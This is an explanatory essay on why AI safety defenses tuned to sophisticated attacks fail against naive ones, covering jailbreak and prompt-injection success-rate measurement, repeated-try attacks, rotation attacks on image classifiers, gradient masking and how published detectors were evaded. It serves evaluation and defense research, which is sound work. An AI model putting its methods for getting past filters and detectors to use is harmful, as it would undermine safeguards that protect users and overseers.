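# Why safety defenses tuned to sophisticated attacks miss naive ones

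## What counts as a defense, a naive attack and a success

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. Much of the field grew up around image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture, after researchers found in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label. It has since expanded to cover the data that models learn from and language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Defenses have repeatedly done well against the attacks researchers find most impressive, usually produced by a computer search, and then failed against something almost anybody could do, such as rotating the photograph, translating the request, or sending the same request a few hundred times. Whether the defense or the test is at fault depends on what the designers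 promised and how the testers counted successes.

### Defenses and threat models

A defense is any measure meant to keep an AI system behaving safely under attack. Some defenses change the model itself, such as adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it so that it learns to resist them. Others work outside the model, such as a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.

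Attacks vary as much as defenses do. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data to change what a model learns. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker diverts a model from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

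*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of the field, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one there may be no experiment that could prove the defense wrong. The paper also concludes that if the designers claim robustness only to changes below a certain size, a larger change that fools the model does not break the defense, though it may show that the defense has little practical use. This distinction is relevant to many disputes about simple attacks.

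Much image research adopted one narrow threat model, the norm-bounded perturbation, in which an attacker must keep changes to an image below a set size, measured pixel by pixel. In the most common form, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a limit ε. Robustness can then be defined exactly, as the model's average error when each image receives the worst change within the limit. A small rotation usually exceeds the limit because it shifts edges, which changes many pixels by a lot, even though a person still recognizes the picture at once.

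Real attackers seldom have to keep their changes within ε. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and tries to evade an automatic copyright detector. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate cropping, a larger border or footage filmed from a television screen. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded model is highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a system that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under less restricted ones. However, a system that scores well against tiny changes may still fail when an image is rotated.

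### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves the attacker's goal. The two can give very different numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite the name, published rates for jailbreaks count goals rather than individual attempts. The researcher takes a list of harmful requests, attacks each one in some number of ways, and reports the share of requests on which the attack worked. Papers often don't state how many ways were tried, or what counts as success for a request attacked, say, fifty times.

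A judge must also decide whether each answer counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model, and it makes mistakes. If it recognizes a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, a true success rate a is measured as ta + f(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail on 50% of requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The rates differ because the judge counts both real successes and failures as successes more often for the first system (t = 90%, f = 30%) than for the second (t = 76%, f = 16%).

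The list of requests can also distort the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in one widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Answering that request is hardly a safety failure, even if the judge counts it as one. The models in that study had answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts with no attack.

### Three senses of "naive"

In an optimized attack, an algorithm searches for an input that makes the model fail. The best-known example against language models is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which adds a short suffix, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts the search at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about a quarter of a million queries for a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A naive attack needs only ordinary tools or plain language. It uses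 no training, no knowledge of the defense and no gradients (calculations that show which way to change an input). The attacker may still try it many times.

The words "static" and "adaptive" describe how an attack relates to a particular defense. A static attack set is a fixed list of attack inputs, collected earlier and reused to test new defenses. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat one defense; *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker starts once the defense is complete and is limited only by the threat model. An optimized attack can easily be static. A suffix that took a quarter of a million queries to find in 2023 can be saved and reused unchanged against new defenses two years later.

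"Naive" can mean that an attack takes little skill, uses little computation, or isn't tailored to the defense. An attack may be naive in one of these senses but not the others.

| Attack | Skill | Computation | Tailoring to the defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a known jailbreak from a forum | little | little | none |
| Running a published suffix search on its default settings | little | much | none |
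| Sending one request a thousand times by script | little | some | none |
| Rewriting a request by hand after each refusal | often much | little | some |
| Redesigning a suffix search around one defense | much | much | full |

Work on image defenses shows most clearly that tailoring an attack to a defense is different from giving the attack more computation. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen defenses whose designers had mostly tried adaptive attacks of their own, and concluded that no one can automate the tailoring, so a faster computer does not replace it.

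An attack can also take skill but little computation. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) observe that research concentrates on powerful algorithms while actual attackers use simple tactics. They looked at web pages that had slipped past a phishing detector and found cropped, masked and stretched logos. Any image editor can make these changes, but Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that choosing them took knowledge of phishing. Bullwinkel and colleagues attack Microsoft's products on the company's behalf to find weaknesses, and report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They base this on experience rather than a controlled comparison. One reason they give is that gradient methods typically need access to the whole model,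 which most commercial systems do not provide.

### When a defense learns the test

A defender can learn a static attack set. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the same is true of any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model, because it produces a fixed distribution of inputs that the defender can sample and train on. The resulting defense may recognize that procedure and little else. This is benchmark overfitting, in which a defense learns to recognize features of the tested attacks instead of the harm.

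Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the mechanism formally. Let x be a prompt, z its label in the training data ("attack" or "benign"), and φ(x) some surface feature, such as a particular word or a position near the end of the prompt. Write I(·; z) for the amount of information that a feature carries about the label. If

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z),

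then training can reach a low error with the rule "reject whenever φ is present". Nothing in the training objective favors the harder rule about intent.

When two harmless exam questions were joined into one prompt, an ordinary Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6%. The model had apparently learned to go by position, since attack examples in such training data tend to put the hostile instruction late in the prompt. In a separate test, inserting one word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while a neutral technical term of similar length had no such effect.

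All of these are refusals of harmless prompts. A harmful prompt without the mark should get through for the same reason, but this is an inference from the rule and needs separate experiments.

### The average and the attacker's choice

A test can hide such a gap even when every count in it is correct. In an invented example, a company's chatbot filter blocks 99% of suffix attacks and 40% of plain rewordings, which are harmful requests put in other words. Each of these is an attack family, a group of attacks that work in the same way. The company tests the filter on 900 suffix prompts and 100 rewordings, perhaps because a program can produce suffixes in bulk. The filter stops 891 of the suffix prompts and 40 of the rewordings, so the company reports a block rate of 93.1%, even though an attacker who uses rewording succeeds 60% of the time.

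The 93.1% depends on the mix of attacks in the test as much as on the filter. If suffixes make up a share w of the test, the block rate is 0.40 + 0.59w, so the same filter can score anything from 40% to 99%. The average can also rise without reducing the attacker's best chance of success, which is 60% with a rewording. Raising the block rate on suffixes from 99% to 99.9% lifts the score to 93.9% but leaves that chance unchanged. Doubling the block rate on rewordings lifts the score to 97.1%, only 3.2 points higher, but cuts the attacker's chance to 20%.

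Worst-case success is the success rate of an attacker who takes the best option available. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) defines both this measure and the average over types of change for image classifiers, and argues that the average is not the most appropriate one for security. Its worst-case measure lets the attacker choose the worst change separately for each input, which is stricter than making the attacker use one family of changes for all inputs. If two families each succeed on half of all requests, but on different halves, an attacker limited to one family succeeds 50% of the time, while one who matches the family to the request always succeeds.

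Security depends on the attacker's best option because the attacker can look for gaps after the defender has committed to a filter, and usually loses almost nothing when a prompt is blocked. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model works. They also insist on Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Nasr and colleagues go further and let the attacker use large amounts of computation, reasoning that a test should measure the defense rather than the attacker's computing resources.

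It is fair to object that most attackers are not the strongest imaginable, and that a company forecasting next month's losses needs to know what its actual attackers do. For accidents, where nobody is choosing an attack, an average over realistic use is the right figure. Apruzzese and colleagues ask for threat models that account for the money and effort an attack takes. But this does little for the company with the filter, because rewording a sentence takes about as little effort as any attack, so such a threat model would have to include it.

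Requiring a strong attacker can mislead testers if they take "strong" to mean "sophisticated". Testing a filter with a million queries that optimize adversarial suffixes shows how well it stops suffixes. The result is only a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate, and the testers would still miss the naive attack that succeeds 60% of the time.

### Repeated tries

An attacker may also take the same option again. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

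1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 2% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Thirty-five tries are enough for an even chance. By the same arithmetic, testers can easily miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

A success rate is hard to interpret without k, the number of tries allowed per request. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for a method that only varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first method was allowed 392 responses per request and GCG only one. With 392 responses, a request that has a 1% chance of succeeding each time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much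 stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if all k tries work. An attack that works nine times in ten will almost surely succeed at least once in ten tries, but it has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. The "at least once" measure is the relevant one for a defender who is worried about a single harmful answer.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and that p is the same for every request, but p varies between real requests. An average of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance, in which case 100 tries break about 87% of them. It could also mean that 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case 100 tries break 2%, the same as one try. Measured rates fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that prompt injections against that model succeeded 4.7% of the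 time with one attempt and 63% with 100, where the formula gives 99%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 3.1% for one attempt against the newer GPT 5.6 Sol and 20.0% within 15, where the formula gives 38%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a separate value for each request, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The share of requests still unbroken after N tries then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α describes how many requests have a chance close to zero. This decline is much slower than the exponential one in the simple formula. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each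 request's observed rate into the simple formula had an average error of 12.0 points, which seems to be largely because a request that survives 100 tries then counts as unbreakable.

Because the spread differs between attacks, their ranking after one try may not hold after more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals did worse on the first try than a model trained to write suffixes, but had done better by 15 tries.

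## Image defenses up to 2018 and attacks by rotation or no change at all

Between about 2014 and 2018, most researchers tested image defenses under the same rules. The defender trains a classifier. The attacker then receives a random image from the test data, adds a norm-bounded perturbation, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels the result. Gilmer and colleagues inferred these rules from the experiments in more than fifty papers, many of which never stated them clearly.

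### The norm-bounded game

Write x for the picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the perturbation

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel. The defender's score is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker adds δ*.

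This version of the game goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also explains why tiny changes can alter a model's output so much. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of the weights is m, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by εmn. With many thousands of pixels, that shift can be large even when ε is too small to see. For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss in place of the weights, which gives the one-step attack x + ε · sign(∇L). On the handwritten digits of MNIST, this attack fooled one network on 89.4% of test images.

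Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, and the error under attack fell to 17.9%. This adversarial training also cut one network's error on ordinary test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. They briefly mentioned that small rotations chosen using the gradient fooled models too.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single objective. If θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over the data, the defender solves

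min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. In practice, the defender attacks each batch of training images using the current model, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. For the attack, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and brings the image back within ε of the original after each step. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε learned to handle the images those attacks produced but had no resistance to PGD.

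Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that a network that withstood PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks. Their MNIST network labeled 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The same kind of network with ordinary training labeled 95.2% of unmodified CIFAR10 images correctly.

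Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure neural networks were within reach. They noted that their guarantee covered only the set of perturbations they had chosen, and left broader notions of visual similarity to later research.

### Rotating and shifting the picture

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran, Mądry and colleagues (2017) tried one such broader notion. Their attacker could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by roughly 10% of its size in each direction. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR10, and 24 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three numbers describe any such change: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift.

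The search for a damaging combination of rotation and shift used three methods. The gradient method started from a random combination and took 200 steps in whichever direction raised the loss. Grid search tried 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, 775 combinations in all. The "worst of k" method drew k combinations at random and kept the one on which the model did worst. The gradient method needs full access to the model, while the other two need only its outputs.

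The table gives accuracy in percent. "Noise-trained" models went through adversarial training against norm-bounded pixel changes; there was no such model for ImageNet.

| Test | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR10, ordinary | CIFAR10, noise-trained | ImageNet, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified pictures | 99.3 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| One random change | 94.2 | 88.0 | 60.9 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
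| Gradient method, 200 steps | 79.8 | 81.2 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 73.3 | 51.2 | 20.1 | 19.4 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 31.4 |

Grid search lowered the ordinary models' accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Ten random tries lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did in every case. For the ordinary CIFAR10 model, even one random change lowered it slightly more than the gradient steps did.

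The gradient method failed because of the shape of the loss. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas. A method that only climbs from its starting point stops at the nearest peak, which may be far below the highest one, and it has no slope to follow in flat areas. For pixel changes, PGD had reached peaks of similar height wherever it started. Anyone who can query the model can try a grid of angles and shifts, because there are only three numbers to vary. A grid over pixels would be infeasible, since even two values for each of MNIST's 784 pixels would give 2^784 images to try.

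One random change made the ordinary CIFAR10 model misclassify 39% of pictures. If ten such tries were independent, at least one would cause an error on more than 99% of pictures, but the measured figure was 80%. The gap arises because the model classifies some pictures correctly under nearly every rotation and gets others wrong under many. The same unevenness makes repeated jailbreak attempts less successful than a formula that assumes independence predicts.

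### What training against pixel noise did to rotation

Under grid search, the noise-trained MNIST model was far less accurate than the model with no defense, 1.2% against 26.0%. Most of the difference came from shifts. With shifts alone, accuracy was 34% for the noise-trained model and 90% for the ordinary one, while with rotations alone the two were about equal. On CIFAR10 the noise-trained model was slightly more accurate, 6.0% against 2.8%, but neither model was robust. The evidence that this defense makes a model more vulnerable to rotations and shifts therefore comes from MNIST. On CIFAR10 it gave almost no protection against them and lowered accuracy on unmodified pictures by 12 points.

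The choice of attack also affected the comparison between the models. A tester who used only the gradient method on MNIST would have measured 81.2% for the noise-trained model and 79.8% for the ordinary one, and might have reported a small improvement.

None of this contradicts what Mądry and colleagues promised, because a rotation usually lies outside ε, but it does show how little they promised. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* offers a possible reason for the harm. It uses an artificial task in which each picture has one pixel that is a strong clue to the label and many that are weak clues. Small noise can make all the weak clues misleading at once, so a model that resists noise has to rely on the strong pixel. A rotation or shift can move that pixel to any of N places, where the model may no longer find it. A model that ignores all those places resists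 rotation but has only the weak clues left, so it fails under noise. The paper proves that for this task the average of the error rates under noise and under rotation can't fall below 1/2 − O(1/√N), which for large N is hardly better than guessing.

Results on real pictures are less extreme. When the same researchers trained MNIST models on both kinds of attack, the best one kept 83.8% accuracy against an attacker who picked the more damaging kind for each picture. Models trained for a single kind had reached 91.4% against noise and 94.6% against rotations and shifts. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise lowered the best model's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. On CIFAR10 the same combination lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

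The rotations fooled models even when no part of the picture left the frame. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture visible and trained new models on the bordered images, but grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. A stronger objection is that a shift can change the correct answer. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor, 2018) points out that in photographs of house numbers, where the label refers to the digit in the center, moving the picture a few pixels may put a neighboring digit there. Whether a change is harmless depends on the task, so it has to be checked for each one.

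Researchers could reduce the weakness once they knew about it. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised grid-search accuracy to 96% on MNIST and 59% on CIFAR10, but only to 33% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues did better by making ten randomly altered copies of each training picture and training on the one the model handled worst. At test time, they also had the model label several randomly altered copies of each picture and used the most common label. Together, the two methods raised accuracy on the three datasets to 98%, 82% and 56%, respectively.

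Newer models handle small shifts better, at least when only their labels are tested. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the camera frame by one pixel, choosing the worst direction for each picture. For DINOv2, a large model trained on a huge image collection, this changed the label on 6.5% of test pictures. The model's internal representation was less stable, which matters when other software uses it directly. In about 38% of cases, the shift changed which other picture had the most similar representation.

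Shifman and Weiss also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee against shifts. The guarantee holds for circular shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappears on the other. In a real camera, a shift brings a new strip of the scene into the picture instead. With a one-pixel shift of this kind, the most similar picture changed in about one case in ten.

### Submitting unmodified pictures

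Gilmer and colleagues proposed an even simpler check on a defense, the test set attack. The attacker submits unmodified pictures of the kind found in the test data until the classifier gets one wrong. Any classifier with a nonzero test error is vulnerable, including every defense they surveyed.

An attacker who submits new, unmodified pictures until the model makes a mistake succeeds on each try with probability r, the ordinary test error, and needs 1/r tries on average. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 defense had an error of 12.7% on unmodified images, compared with 4.8% for ordinary training. The attacker would therefore need about 8 pictures on average to find a mistake in the defended model and about 21 in the undefended one. Many published defenses also raised test error, so by this measure they were worse than no defense.

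The comparison holds only for attackers who don't alter the picture and don't care which picture the model gets wrong. Someone who has to get one particular photograph past a filter can't substitute another. The defended model is still much better against an attacker who adds optimized noise, which reduces an undefended CIFAR10 model to about 0% accuracy. The 2014 result on MNIST also shows that adversarial training doesn't always raise test error.

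Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, suggested weighting a defense's errors on clean and attacked inputs by how often an attacker is present. For one ImageNet defense, the gain under attack outweighed the loss on clean images only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs. That threshold is probably too low, because accuracy under attack is measured only against attacks people have tried, and a stronger attack would reduce the defense's benefit.

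An attacker who finds one mistake can usually send it again. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out what follows if the attacker may submit m pictures and repeats the first one that works. The error rate under attack is then about

(m − 1/r) / m.

With r = 2% and m = 10,000, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and then succeeds on nearly all the remaining 9,950, for an error rate of 99.5%. The same formula gives error rates of 99.9% for the CIFAR10 model with the defense and 99.8% for the one without it. The defended model is still worse, but the difference has almost no practical importance because the attacker succeeds almost every time against both.

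Goodfellow disagreed on this point with his coauthors on the critique by Gilmer and colleagues. They treated a rise in test error as a loss of security and wanted defenders to reduce the error. Goodfellow calculated that holding this attacker to a 5% error rate over 10,000 tries would require a test error of about 0.01%, which he doubted was possible for many tasks. Adding randomness to the model's answers helps only partly, because an attacker who finds even one picture that the model usually gets wrong can keep sending it and win more than half the time. Goodfellow proposed models that keep changing after release, so that an attacker may not be able to exploit the same mistake twice, but he offered this as a research direction, not a finished defense.

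How much the attack matters depends on the consequences of a failed try. Goodfellow contrasts a guarded entrance with a detector of faked images. A person who keeps returning to the entrance in different disguises will probably be arrested, but an attacker facing the detector can upload one fake after another from anonymous accounts until one gets through, then spread it widely.

Some evidence also counts against treating test error as a measure of security. Galloway and colleagues compared two small networks that read house numbers. The one trained with a penalty on large weights was right on 90% of unmodified pictures, and the other on 94%. When an attack pushed each digit toward a particular wrong label, the less accurate network's answers lost about 0.50 bits of information about the true digit, while the more accurate network's lost about 0.75. Two networks on one dataset can't settle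 whether test error measures security, but they show that a less accurate model can be more robust to an attack.

### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on image defenses often justified concern about small perturbations by warning that someone might alter a stop sign so subtly that people would notice nothing but a self-driving car would fail to recognize it. Gilmer and colleagues asked why an attacker who wanted to cause a crash would choose this method. Such a change takes expertise and a lot of work, and it may fail on the car's actual system, in different light, or from another angle. Knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

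A defense against the subtle attack protects the car only if attackers would choose that attack, and they have little reason to while an easier one works better. Wind also knocks signs over, and some intersections have no sign where there should be one. Designers therefore need a car that copes with a missing sign anyway, which also makes misreading a sign less dangerous. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists invisible noise but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

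They did not measure the resources either attack requires. They granted that a less noticeable change may last longer before anyone repairs it and may be easier to deny. But they looked for a real system in which the attacker had to make an undetectable change, and found none.

Changing only the background of an image, and leaving the digit and the pixels next to it alone, cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST defense to 0%. At the time, nobody had broken that defense within its own rules. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no access to the model's weights or training data and needed a median of 6 tries to cause an error. A person can still read the digit after either attack. Raising ε, the defense's limit on pixel changes, would not have fixed the background problem, because a limit large enough to include those changes would also include images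 of other digits.

### The small-perturbation game as basic research

Goodfellow gave the best justification for the game in a 2018 lecture. Researchers want to know how a classifier behaves on inputs outside the dataset, but people have to label those inputs first, which is slow and expensive. If ε is small enough, a picture within ε of a labeled one must have the same label, so a computer can score the test. On this view, ε keeps the labels correct and was never meant to describe what attackers do, or even what people can see. Researchers should make it as large as they can without changing the correct label, so that they can test more inputs. Goodfellow called the game the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient, and described it as irrelevant to most practical purposes.

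That is a fair defense of the experiments, but a weaker defense of the papers in Gilmer and colleagues' survey that presented small perturbations as a serious danger to commercial systems and offered their defenses as protection. Fruit fly research is useful to medicine only when the findings carry over to people. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would do well both within ε and on inputs that are harder to score, but he reported in the same lecture that this had not happened. The best defenses came from training directly on the score, and their robustness did not extend beyond ε.

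*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest to replace the older one based on norm-bounded perturbations. The classifier must tell birds from bicycles but may decline to answer. The attacker can submit any picture that plainly shows one or the other, and a single confident mistake breaks the defense. *Position* (2025) still counted even robustness to norm-bounded perturbations among the field's largely unsolved problems.

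## Rules for testing image defenses, 2018 to 2020, and the changes they left out

Many image defenses proved weak even against norm-bounded attacks. By July 2018, later papers had refuted the reported scores of 18 defenses, according to a count by Gilmer and colleagues. Often, the attack in the original test had failed for reasons unrelated to safety, and the designers mistook this for evidence that the defense worked.

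### Detectors and the attacks they had seen

Some defenders built detectors to reject attacked pictures instead of trying to label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first assumed an attacker who doesn't know a detector exists and runs a strong optimized attack on the classifier alone. On the resulting images, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported.

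One detector used the classifier's internal layers and caught 99% of the pictures made by older, weaker attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector scored each picture by how typical it was of its class. On CIFAR10, it scored 80% of attacked pictures as more typical than their originals.

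Carlini and Wagner then assumed an attacker who knows how the detector works. In the basic version of this attack, the attacker starts from a picture x and looks for the picture x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′)],

where ℓ falls as the classifier moves toward the wrong label, ℓ_D falls as the detector's alarm score drops, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. With variations for each design, this attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five of them had added no protection, three had added a little, and two had helped only on simple datasets.

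The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected pictures when the answers varied. It caught 60% of the pictures from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner tailored to it. They worked out why the attack had mostly failed, rewrote its objective, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR10 the attack needed changes about five times as large as before, though they were still too small to see. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defense withstood an adaptive attack.

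Another detector worked on MNIST because the digits are centered on a blank background. Pixels at the edge are almost always exactly zero, and the usual attacks raise them slightly above zero. The detector picked up that difference, so an attacker could evade it by leaving the edge pixels unchanged. CIFAR10 photographs have no blank margin, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and ordinary pictures in that dataset.

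The detectors only partly fit the pattern of naive attacks beating sophisticated defenses, because the attacks that broke them took more skill than those in the original tests. But in the margin case, the defense detected a trace left by particular attacks rather than the harm they do, and a naive attack would not leave that trace.

### Gradient masking

Most optimized attacks on images follow the gradient. If the gradient is missing or points the wrong way, the attack fails even when many misclassified pictures exist within ε of the original, a problem called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six completely and one partly, within the threat models the designers had chosen.

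One defense, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, but occasionally it flips a digit. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The designers built a special attack for the encoding, combined it with adversarial training, and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR10.

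Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding when computing the model's answer but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. These gradients are slightly wrong, but following them over many steps still produces a misclassified picture. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, so the encoding had made the defense worse, probably because the model had trained only against the weak special attack.

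Randomness can hide the gradient too. One defense randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its designers considered an attack that accounted for many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices at each step, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from the 32.8% the designers had reported to zero. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defenses in the study that did not mask gradients, and its score held up.

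### Hardness inversion

A reader can sometimes spot a masked gradient from the published numbers alone. Suppose that everything a weak attacker can do, a strong attacker can do as well. Write B for the weak attacker's options and A for the strong attacker's. Since B ⊆ A,

max over A of the loss ≥ max over B of the loss.

If a paper reports that the stronger attacker did worse, the search through A must have missed something. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for reported robustness that is higher against a strictly more powerful attacker. The results for thermometer encoding showed this before anyone broke the defense. Its designers measured 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model, but only 67% against pictures made against a different model, an attack that uses no knowledge of the defended one. An attacker with full access could have submitted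 the same pictures, so the 80% figure was too high.

Random noise is the crudest weak attack, and it is a good check on a gradient attack because it should do much worse. In Goodfellow and colleagues' simple model, with n pixels and weights of average size m, an attacker who follows the gradient and changes each pixel by ε shifts the weighted sum by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so the typical shift is only about εm√n. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, this is 28 times smaller. If random noise finds errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is broken. Gradient masking can't stop random noise, because noise doesn't use the gradient.

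The earlier result, in which ten random rotations did more damage than 200 gradient steps, is a hardness inversion because both attackers could choose from the same rotations. It is not a hardness inversion when rotating a picture does more damage than adding noise bounded by ε. Most rotations change the picture by more than ε allows, so neither attacker can make all the changes available to the other. A test can therefore pass every check for hardness inversion and still give no information about rotated pictures.

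### The 2019 checklist

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist. Several of its items are orderings that must hold if the attacks are working:

| What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
| --- | --- |
| An attack with many steps beats an attack with one | The many-step attack is stuck |
| A larger ε never lowers the attack's success | The attack is faulty |
| At a very large ε, accuracy falls to the level of guessing | The attack misses changes that must exist |
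| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early |
| Gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones, including 10,000 or more random tries per picture | The defense masks gradients |
| A randomized defense fails once its random choices are fixed | The attack itself doesn't work |

The check at very large ε works because an attacker with enough room to change an image can erase it. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, and no classifier can do better than guess. Tramèr and colleagues later used this check to find the fault in a defense that combined many small classifiers. Its designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 on a task with ten classes, and had cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence that they were not masking gradients. The code took logarithms in a way that made the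 gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr's team removed that step and used a better attack objective, accuracy on CIFAR10 at ε = 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

Carlini and colleagues also ask testers to combine attack results image by image, because an attacker can pick whichever attack works best on each one. Reporting only each attack's average doesn't show how much damage that choice can do.

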